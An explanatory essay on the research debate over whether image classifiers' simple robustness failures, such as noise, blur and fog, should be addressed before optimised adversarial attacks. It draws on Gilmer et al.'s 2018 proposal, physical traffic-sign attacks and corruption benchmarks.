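# Whether simple robustness failures should be fixed before sophisticated adversarial attacks are studied

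## What the dispute is about

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its input changes in ways that should not affect them. Some researchers test it with accidentally degraded inputs, such as photographs with noise or blur. Others compute the most harmful change, as an attacker would. They disagree about whether to fix the simple failures before turning to sophisticated attacks or to study strong attacks from the start.

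The widely used image classifier ResNet-50 fails in both ways. It is a neural network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their robustness, lists ResNet-50's accuracy as 76.52% on clean test photographs, 38.12% on photographs with common kinds of damage such as random noise, and 0.0% on photographs with small computed changes that move no colour value by more than 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

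The dispute is about which failure deserves attention first. Cameras produce noise in poor light, and noise is one of a group of everyday problems that make the classifier lose half of its correct answers. A change computed to cause errors makes it lose all of them, but such a change occurs only when someone wants the error and knows how to produce it.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the small computed change widely known in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an algorithm to search for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture, and for every picture they tried, it found one that the eye could hardly detect. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, computed changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel made one small network mislabel every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused the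 same network no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. Szegedy and colleagues described the altered pictures their algorithm found as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits.

They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, but the term has since gained a wider meaning. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, writes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field has no agreed definition and that he now prefers a broad one, in which the attacker need not start from a clean image or keep the change small. His example is a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, a scene he deliberately looked for to fool a vision model. The model's only tag for the picture was "material". His definition also includes attempts that fail to fool the model, so the error rate on adversarial examples can be below 100%.

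The narrow usage is still current. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses "adversarial example" to mean a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted perturbation to a real one.

The choice of definition matters to the dispute because the narrow meaning excludes most simple attacks before anyone has argued about their importance. It limits the study of adversarial examples to tiny changes to normal inputs, so a heavily blurred logo on a fraudulent web page does not count, however well it works, and neither does a picture made from scratch. The broad meaning includes such attacks because it covers any input that someone has deliberately designed to make a model err. A perturbation, meaning a change to an input that the model handled correctly, is one way of making such an input.

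### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model is a statement of an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of any defence, because without one, a claim of security often can't be disproved by experiment. Attackers' goals differ. For example, an attacker who wants to get past a face recognition system into a guarded building needs the system to mistake him for a person with access, not just for somebody else.

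A white-box attacker knows the model's internals in full, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Goodfellow complains, however, that authors use "black box" for quite different amounts of access. One attacker may see only the model's top label, while another also sees the probability the model gives to every label.

The attacker's abilities define the action space, the set of inputs he is able and allowed to submit. For an attacker trying to get malware past a detector, it contains every program that still does the damage. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that such a program does not need to look like any particular harmless one.

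Research on images has mostly used a far smaller action space, and has drawn its edge with an $l_p$ norm, a measure of the size of a perturbation. For a perturbation $\delta$ with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$, one for each pixel value,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values by 3, 0 and −4. The $l_1$ norm is the sum of the sizes of these changes, which is 7. The $l_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, which is 5. The $l_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest single change, which is 4. The test that reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero used an $l_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

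If attackers can make only small enough changes to a picture, its correct label cannot change, so a computer can grade the model's answers without a person checking every altered picture. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game. He considers it useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but not a model of real attacks.

### From random changes to computed ones

A change that nobody notices can do more harm than plain noise because an attacker can use the gradient of the loss to choose it. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient with respect to the input lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little, so an attacker who has the gradient knows in which direction to push each value.

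Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy turned this into a one-step recipe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the $l_\infty$ limit. The attack moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the attacker then clips any value that has left the legal range. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the method's best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon".

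A simplified case shows why an attacker's changes have more effect than random changes of the same size. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A simple model might add them up with weights of +1 or −1 and decide by the total. If an attacker moves each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, every move raises the total, which shifts by about 1,505. If the directions are random, most of the moves cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 4. The ratio is roughly 390, the square root of 150,528.

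Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version for linear classifiers and for others whose decision boundaries bend only slightly: to cause an error, noise in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest change that would cause one, where $d$ is the number of input values. An attacker who can search only a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions still needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one. Even a limited choice of direction therefore helps an attacker a lot, and a model's robustness to random noise is a poor guide to how it will perform against someone searching for harmful changes.

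A simple attack requires no optimisation or knowledge of machine learning. Examples include random changes, guesswork and ordinary editing. In an optimised attack, an algorithm searches for an input that makes the model fail, often using gradients. Some search algorithms use only the model's answers, so an optimised attack does not have to be white-box. The standard set of attacks that Croce and colleagues run on each classifier includes one such algorithm. An attack is adaptive when its designer knows the defence and tailors the attack to defeat it.

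The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answers for the attacked inputs. Random noise is a poor substitute for these attacks, and Goodfellow and his co-authors call it "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

### Average error and worst-case error

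Corruption robustness, a model's accuracy on inputs degraded by chance, is the usual measure when there is no attacker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a standard test for it with 15 kinds of corruption, including several sorts of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog and heavy image compression, each at five strengths. They average the score over all of these and contrast this with adversarial robustness, which measures the worst case.

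The contrast is clearest when both measures use the same set of changes. Call the set $\Delta$, let $P$ be a rule for drawing a change from it at random, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 when the model $f$ makes an error and 0 when it does not. Then

$$\text{average error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\, \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\},$$

$$\text{worst-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}.$$

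Take four photographs and a set of just three changes, each equally likely.

| Photograph | Change A | Change B | Change C | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | right | right | wrong | 1/3 | 1 |
| Cup | right | right | right | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | wrong | right | right | 1/3 | 1 |
| Owl | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | | 42% | 75% |

Worst-case error is never lower than average error, because the average of a row of zeros and ones cannot exceed the largest number in the row. The two are equal only when the model gets every change right or every change wrong, as with the cup and the owl.

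The two figures for ResNet-50 still can't be compared directly. Fog alters a picture by far more than 4/255 per colour value, so the 38.12% and the 0.0% come from different sets of changes, and neither can be derived from the other. A model might withstand every tiny change and still fail on foggy pictures.

Even within one set, a low average failure rate can hide a bad worst case. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. That rate may be good enough if failures occur only by chance, but Goodfellow notes that an attacker who finds the failing input can send it every time.

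Worst-case error is also harder to measure than average error. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws give a decent estimate of average error. Worst-case error usually can't be measured exactly, because nobody can check every permitted change to a picture. Researchers instead run the strongest attack they have and count the failures. This count is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, so a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is.

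### What "first" can mean

People who say that simple failures should come first may be making any of three claims. One is that more people and money should go to studying noise and rotations than to studying optimised attacks, with both kinds of work going on at once. Speech recognition researchers have long divided their effort this way. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, they give street noise and background chatter more attention than adversarial audio because such noise is "ever-present and unsolved".

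Another claim is that if an attacker's action space includes the simple changes, a model that resists every attack in that space must also resist the simple ones. This follows from the definition of a worst case, but it doesn't settle which problem researchers should work on first. Someone might find a method that defeats the strong attacker, and therefore the weak one, without ever having worked on noise. The claim also doesn't apply when the attacker's space leaves out the simple changes, as with fog and an attacker limited to changes of 4/255.

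The remaining claim is that work on optimised attacks should wait until models handle the simple failures. This is the hardest claim to defend, because it requires showing that early work on strong attacks would be wasted, or at least worth less than the work it displaces.

For a company with a product to fix, the answer also depends on the inputs the product receives. If attackers supply a share $q$ of the inputs, the expected accuracy is $(1-q)$ times the accuracy on clean inputs plus $q$ times the accuracy under attack. Goodfellow applies this to two ImageNet models, one undefended and one with a defence that somewhat reduces its accuracy on clean pictures. The defended model is the better choice only if at least about 7.1% of inputs are adversarial. He warns that the figure is uncertain, because a smarter attack could lower either model's accuracy further.

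Researchers may have reasons to study a failure even if no company needs to fix it soon. Carlini and colleagues list two that are unrelated to security: a strong attack can expose rare faults that random testing would miss, and the gap between how people and machines perform under attack measures how differently they make decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems help drive progress, but advise researchers not to concentrate too heavily on any one of them, including the $l_p$ limit.

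Supporters of the simple-first view argue that simple failures deserve attention before optimised attacks, because real attackers often lack expertise in machine learning and look for the easiest way in. They also argue that resisting these attackers is what *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls "a necessary step" towards resisting an expert who can take the same actions.

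The worst-case view is that researchers must study strong attacks from the start, because weaker tests give false assurance. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an adversary who will take as long as the best attack requires, and they consider testing with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Goodfellow co-authored both papers, so the two views do not come from separate groups of researchers.

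## The 2018 proposal to study simple attackers first

In July 2018, Gilmer and four colleagues from Google Brain and Princeton University asked researchers who claim to improve security to start from what real attackers can do, and to deal with crude attacks before sophisticated ones. They had surveyed dozens of papers that proposed defences against small computed changes on security grounds, and could not find a real product whose safety depended on stopping such changes.

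They accepted small changes as a subject for basic research, since an error is worth removing however someone found it, but they objected to the security claim. Anyone who makes that claim, they wrote, should name at least one real system and describe a realistic attack on it. As a model they offered a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that coped with deliberately misspelled words. A determined spammer could still beat the filter, but it dealt with a trick that spammers commonly used at the time.

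### What an attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five groups by action space. The groups differ in whether the attacker chooses the starting input and in which constraints the submitted input must meet.

| Action space | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change an input he did not choose, so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
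| Content-preserving perturbation | Change an input he did not choose in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that seems genuine to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in innocent-sounding audio |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries the necessary content | Sending an advertisement past a spam filter as a picture |
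| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Pirate streams and spam are everyday attacks. People who rebroadcast a fight crop the picture, enlarge its background or re-film a television screen, and viewers put up with the result because they want to see the fight. The voice assistant is a weaker example, as the authors admit. The audio has to sound innocent only if somebody is in the room and the device doesn't answer the command aloud.

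The 2018 paper found no convincing real case of an attacker who is limited to indistinguishable perturbations. An attacker often benefits from being subtle, because he can deny what he did or keep doing it for longer. But if a subtle change fails, he can make a more obvious one or start from a different input, so a defence that stops only invisible changes still leaves him many options. The paper accepts that a real case might yet be found, but recommends that researchers study a range of action spaces even then.

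Yet more than fifty of the defence papers they read used rules close to this empty category, limiting the $l_p$ size of changes to a random picture. This limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change in every $l_p$ norm. Two altered pictures at the same $l_2$ distance from the original can also look completely different.

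A 2018 blog post with the same title as the paper supports its main argument but points out that "content-preserving", one of the categories Gilmer and colleagues prefer, is hard to define. To say which changes preserve a picture's content, one has to know which pictures a person would treat as the same for the task, and working that out may be as difficult as building a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues see the difficulty too, since some of the best available measures of image similarity are themselves neural networks, the kind of model being tested. As a practical substitute, they suggest listing families of changes that plainly keep the content, training the model on some families and testing it on the others.

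### Finding errors without computing them

The simplest attack in the paper is the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Every defence in the survey was vulnerable to it, because each made some errors on clean data. ResNet-50 mislabels about 23% of clean ImageNet photographs, so an attacker submitting random ones would find an error after about four on average. Many defences raise the error rate on clean data, which makes the defended model easier to attack in this way than the undefended one.

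Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, were already doing something similar for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for their successes and found that a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume had fooled the app. People post the pictures that fool the app, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often it fails, but it does show that people with no special knowledge, and no access to the model beyond its answers, can find failures.

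The paper also reports two tests of a model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model was then the best defence under the usual rules. It was meant to withstand any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit.

Gilmer and colleagues used the digit classifier as a stand-in for a filter that stops people from posting compromising pictures of somebody they want to harass. A harasser can alter the picture as much as he likes as long as the victim is still recognisable, so the attacker was allowed to make any change that left the digit legible. The researchers kept every pixel brighter than 0.7 unchanged, as well as every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, and altered only the remaining background. The model's accuracy under this attack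 was 0%.

Madry's group had claimed resistance only to changes of up to 0.3, so the model's errors did not contradict that claim. But the claim covered very little of what a harasser could do. Raising the limit would not have solved the problem, because the altered digits were so far from the originals that any $l_p$ limit wide enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits.

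The other, cruder test was to draw a line across the digit at a random angle and, if the model still gave the right answer, to try a different line. The median number of tries before an error was 6. This attack needs no information about the model or its training data.

If every try is independent and has the same chance $p$ of success, a median of 6 means that half of the attacks have failed six times in a row:

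$$(1-p)^6 = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad p = 1 - 2^{-1/6} \approx 0.11.$$

If a model gets 89% of randomly marked digits right and each try is independent, an attacker who can try 20 times has a chance of $1-(1-0.11)^{20}$, or about 90%, of causing at least one error. The model is therefore close to useless against such an attacker. To keep the attacker's chance below 1%, the defender would have to cut the error rate per try from 11% to about 0.05%.

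The 90% figure assumes equal odds for every digit, but some digits are probably easier to spoil than others. Suppose a random line works one time in three on half of the digits and one time in fifty on the rest. The median is still 6, but after 20 tries the attacker has spoiled only about 67% of the digits. The experiment did not measure the 90% figure, which illustrates how tries add up.

A website can also defend itself without changing the model. If it bans users after their first prohibited upload, this attacker gets one try instead of 20, and his chance of success falls from 90% to 11%. Gilmer and colleagues cite such bans, and buttons that let other users report a picture, as reasons why even a weak classifier may be worth using.

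### The reasons for starting with simple attackers

The 2018 proposal makes its recommendation in a mild and a strong form. The mild form is that researchers should not neglect simple attackers while working on white-box ones. The strong form, a few sentences later, recommends "first focusing on simpler attacks". The proposal gives three reasons: simple attackers are more likely, resisting them is a necessary step towards resisting stronger ones, and progress against them is easier to measure.

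*An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the paper, supports the argument from likelihood. It advises anyone protecting a system to plan for "an army of internet trolls" before planning for an expert. This is reasonable advice about a typical attacker, but it applies less well to a system where an attacker stands to gain a lot, because that attacker can hire an expert or learn the skills.

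The argument that robustness to a simple attacker is a necessary step toward robustness to a sophisticated one holds only if both have the same action space, as when both may draw lines across a digit. Even then, it doesn't follow that simple attackers should be studied first, because a method that withstood the worst possible line would also withstand random ones.

The same logic is more convincing as a guide to testing. A simple attack is easy to run, and a model that fails against it doesn't need a more demanding test. Once the digit model has failed after six random lines, nobody needs gradients to know that an expert could beat it. The logic also helps identify bad tests. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for a result in which a model seems to do better against a strictly stronger attacker, such as one who knows its internals, than against a weaker one who doesn't.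 Since the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, such a result means that the strong attack was badly run.

In practice, defending against one kind of attacker has helped less against the other than the argument might suggest. Madry's model resisted optimised attacks within its limit but failed against random lines, which were outside that limit. The proposal also concedes in a footnote that training on random changes helps less than training on computed ones.

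Their earlier theoretical work shows how wide the gap can be. On an artificial, high-dimensional dataset, they found that an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in 100 million. An attacker submitting random inputs would need more than 100 million tries on average to find one, so the low error rate effectively stops him but not an expert. They noted that nobody had shown an equally tight link between test error and nearby errors for real images. Researchers took up that question in 2019 using noisy photographs.

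One argument for studying simple attackers first is that worst-case robustness is hard to measure. Finding the worst change within an $l_p$ limit is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. By 2018 other researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported. Accuracy on random changes is easier to measure because it can be estimated from a sample.

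Simple attackers are also easier to prepare for. If someone's method of producing inputs doesn't depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed stream of inputs, and the defender can train on a sample of them. Networks trained this way on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots, learned to read them better than people could. The defender loses this advantage if an attacker studies the new model and changes his method. Holding back some families of changes for the test is meant to imitate an attacker with new ideas, but the proposal expresses doubt that this will be enough against an intelligent one.

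Simple failures are easy to measure, which is a good reason to measure them but a weaker reason to put off measuring sophisticated attacks, because the two measurements are of different things. A model's accuracy on random lines precisely measures its robustness to an attacker who draws random lines, but it gives only a lower limit on an expert's chance of success.

For content-preserving changes, however, the choice is less stark. A worst-case test needs an exact description of what the attacker may do, and nobody has one for "any change that keeps the content". People do know how to describe parts of that space, such as lines, crops, rotations and altered backgrounds, and listing them helps prepare for both weak and strong attacks. The advice to understand the action space first is therefore easier to defend than the advice to defeat simple attackers first.

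### Stop signs, stickers and tape

Gilmer and colleagues consider each attack in the defence papers and conclude that a motivated person would often choose a method with no machine learning in it instead. A driver could in theory print a number plate with a computed pattern that traffic cameras misread, but the photograph may then just go to a human reviewer. Mud or a retractable cover also stops the reviewer from reading the plate. Somebody impersonating an employee at a guarded door would rather wear a good mask, which may fool the guard, than patterned glasses that fool only the software.

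Their main example is the stop sign. In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues computed stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign, and many papers on tiny changes to images cited such attacks as their motivation. But the stickers were large and easy to see. They also took expertise to make, and might not work on a car whose software the attacker had never seen. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down, which works regardless of the camera or lighting.

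Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker, because wind can knock signs down. They also have to cope with signs that appear where they shouldn't, and the 2018 proposal gives the example of pedestrians in shirts with road signs printed on them. Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, later got Waymo's driverless cars to stop by wearing a stop-sign T-shirt, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024).

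In 2023 a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel used an even easier method, disabling robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the hood. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the group said that "anyone can do it". The cone need not make the car mislabel anything. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker can reach his goal without causing a labelling error, research on labelling errors may be missing something important about the system's security.

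Some failures at stop signals involve no attacker. NTSB, the US accident investigator, reports that Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for school buses, then moved off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. From this description, the cause seems to be a bad driving decision rather than a misread sign, so a better sign classifier might not have prevented it.

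A bag, however, also hides the sign from human drivers, so somebody will probably report it. A computed sticker might make a car read one speed limit as another while people still see the right number, which a bag can't do. This is the best reason for an attacker to put in the extra work of making one.

The security company McAfee found that even fooling a car's camera with an altered road sign might not need computation. Its researchers first put computed stickers on a 35 mph sign, which made the cameras in two 2016 Teslas read 85. They then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working, and found that a single strip of black tape about two inches long, extending the middle bar of the 3, was enough. With cruise control on, one of the cars began to accelerate towards 85 until the driver braked. A 2020 version of the camera did not make the mistake, although McAfee calls its testing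 of that version very limited.

Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Anybody with tape could have carried out the final attack, and the commercial camera was easier to fool than McAfee's own laboratory classifier, which had withstood partial covering and randomly placed stickers. But the researchers found the tape attack by simplifying an optimised one, and they might not have looked at the middle of the 3 otherwise.

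In 2018 it was not yet known whether computed adversarial signs would fool commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success on a commercial system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried three published methods for hiding signs from cameras, using four recent car models. Because the cars' software was secret, they computed the stickers on public sign-recognition models. They drove past each sign three times.

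The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models that the attacker had not seen. Of 30 combinations of method, public model, car and sign, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, worked every time. The rates in the original papers were a poor guide to which method would succeed. A method with a reported rate of only 18.9% fooled this car on all three drives, while one with a reported rate of 89.8% fooled none of the cars.

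Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might detect it, whereas a false sign needs to work only once. Suppose that there are six such moments, and that the attack works at each with an independent chance of one half. Then

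$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = 0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%, \qquad P(\text{show a false sign}) = 1-0.5^6 \approx 98.4\%.$$

In practice, moments are not independent, but a calculation using measured rates supports the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, one published method hid stop signs from unfamiliar models 12.4% of the time and made false stop signs appear 64.2% of the time.

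However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the two successful attacks were on a car that had it. The tests were also limited to drives at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and three drives per combination are too few to distinguish an attack that never works from one that works occasionally.

False signs have since fooled real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes posters, made with an image generator, that a car's camera system recognizes as a road sign. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% mistook the images for the real sign. The posters worked 97% of the time in tests on two commercial cars, with ten drives for each scenario.

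These tests support the 2018 claim that computed attacks transfer unreliably, at least for hiding signs, but not the stronger claim that such attacks fail on real products. Putting a bag over a stop sign is still a better way to make a car miss it. But a computed method can now make a car detect a sign that most people don't see, and a printed copy of a real sign would not serve that purpose. McAfee nevertheless called its own attack "highly academic at this time", and a successful demonstration is not evidence that anyone outside a laboratory has a reason to copy it.

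### Which errors matter

The 2018 paper contains two views on how to judge a defence. The main text treats a higher error rate on clean data as a loss of security, on the grounds that a model with more errors in the space of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed, and a separate subsection gives his view.

He argues that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter. For security, it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it on many models. His example is the fast gradient sign method. The altered pictures it computes take up no volume in the space of possible pictures, yet most undefended models are very likely to get them wrong.

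This helps with another objection in the blog post that shares the paper's title, which is that the line between a secure model and an accurate one blurs if any mistake an attacker might use counts as an adversarial example. Goodfellow's questions restore some of the distinction, because two models with the same error rate can differ greatly in how easily someone can find and reuse their errors. But the questions don't automatically favour research on optimised attacks. McAfee's strip of tape was cheap and repeatable and worked on two car models, so the error it caused would also be serious by Goodfellow's standard.

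Goodfellow's advice is to choose a model for the conditions it will face. To assume that there is never an attacker is too optimistic, and to assume that every input comes from one is too pessimistic. The sum behind this choice is short. Suppose that a defence costs $a$ percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, and that a share $q$ of inputs are attacked. The defence raises overall accuracy when

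$$qb > (1-q)a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With a loss of 4 points and a gain of 50, the break-even share is 4/54, or about 7.4%. This is close to Goodfellow's 7.1% for two ImageNet models, where the defence was adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training.

The same comparison includes a third model with ordinary adversarial training. It is never the best choice, even for middle values of $q$, although it beats the undefended model under attack and the pairing model on clean data. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

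| Model | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on attacked inputs | Overall accuracy when 7.4% are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 10% | 74.8% |
| Partly defended | 77% | 30% | 73.5% |
| Strongly defended | 76% | 60% | 74.8% |

The undefended model is best below 7.4%, and the strongly defended model is best above it. The partly defended model is never best, because it loses 3 points on clean data for too small a gain.

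The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting an advertisement through. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share in the example falls from 7.4% to 0.8%. A bank might accept the defence at that share, but the makers of Not Hotdog would have little reason to.

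A stronger attack could also change the result, as Goodfellow warns. The 7.1% comes from an optimised attack with ten steps. If a stronger one reduced the defended model's advantage in the example from 50 points to 10, the break-even share would rise to 4/14, or about 29%. A company that expects attackers to supply a tenth of its inputs would then be better off without the defence. It could learn this only by testing with the stronger attack.

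## Noisy, blurred and rotated images

If simple and adversarial failures had the same cause, fixing either kind would also reduce the other, and it would matter less which was fixed first. Researchers tested this on image classifiers between 2017 and 2019, with mixed results. Training a model against small adversarial changes also made it better at handling random noise, and training it on noise gave some protection against adversarial changes. But adversarial training did little or nothing to help models classify rotated images, and both kinds of training made them worse at classifying foggy ones.

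These results come from the networks of that period. They show how the two kinds of robustness can diverge, but not whether they still do in the vision models of 2026 or in multimodal models, which take both images and text.

### A benchmark for accidental damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the 15 corruptions in their ImageNet benchmark from four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults. Each imitates something that happens to real pictures, such as motion blur when a camera moves quickly or frost when ice forms on the lens. Each corruption has five strengths, so the test has 75 versions. The software draws a different fog cloud for every picture.

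Researchers are not supposed to train on these 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a model copes with unfamiliar damage. Earlier work had shown that training on one type of blur does not prepare a network for other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four other corruptions, such as mud or rain on the lens, for use during development.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the corruption error is

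$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it measures how much error the corruptions add.

A network can do better than AlexNet on one score and worse on the other. Suppose that AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% on clean pictures to 80% on damaged ones, while a newer network's rises from 23.9% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or about 78%. But the damage added 38.1 points to its error rate and only 36.5 to AlexNet's, so its relative score is about 104%.

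Something very similar happened with ResNet-50.

| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images. The last three networks in the table did improve on both scores, although nobody had designed them to resist corruption. General progress therefore made some simple failures rarer.

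A companion test uses short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed slightly, the predictions of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, switched between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. One method that made predictions steadier was adversarial logit pairing, the defence from Goodfellow's break-even calculation. It came from research on optimised attacks, and attackers had already found a way around it, but on a reduced version of ImageNet it still cut the rate of switching by 41% across noise, blur, weather and digital changes.

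A benchmark score also depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that robustness to one corruption often goes along with robustness to another, and argues that how well a benchmark estimates robustness varies a lot with the corruptions chosen. Three of the 15 standard corruptions are kinds of noise, so a method that helps only with noise still improves results on a fifth of the benchmark.

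Even the file format can affect accuracy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network on the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark. The network classified 57% of the pictures correctly when the researchers added the noise themselves. It classified only 10% correctly on the published files, which contain the same type of noise after light JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

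### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether computed changes need an explanation of their own. They argued that a model that makes even occasional errors on pictures with random noise should also be expected to make errors on pictures very close to clean ones.

The argument is simplest for a flat decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. Suppose that a correctly labelled picture lies at distance $d$ from such a boundary, and that every point beyond it is an error. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $\delta$ is the noise, this part is $u \cdot \delta$, which also follows a bell curve with standard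 deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate in noise, $\mu$, is the chance that it exceeds $d$:

$$\mu = P(u \cdot \delta > d) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

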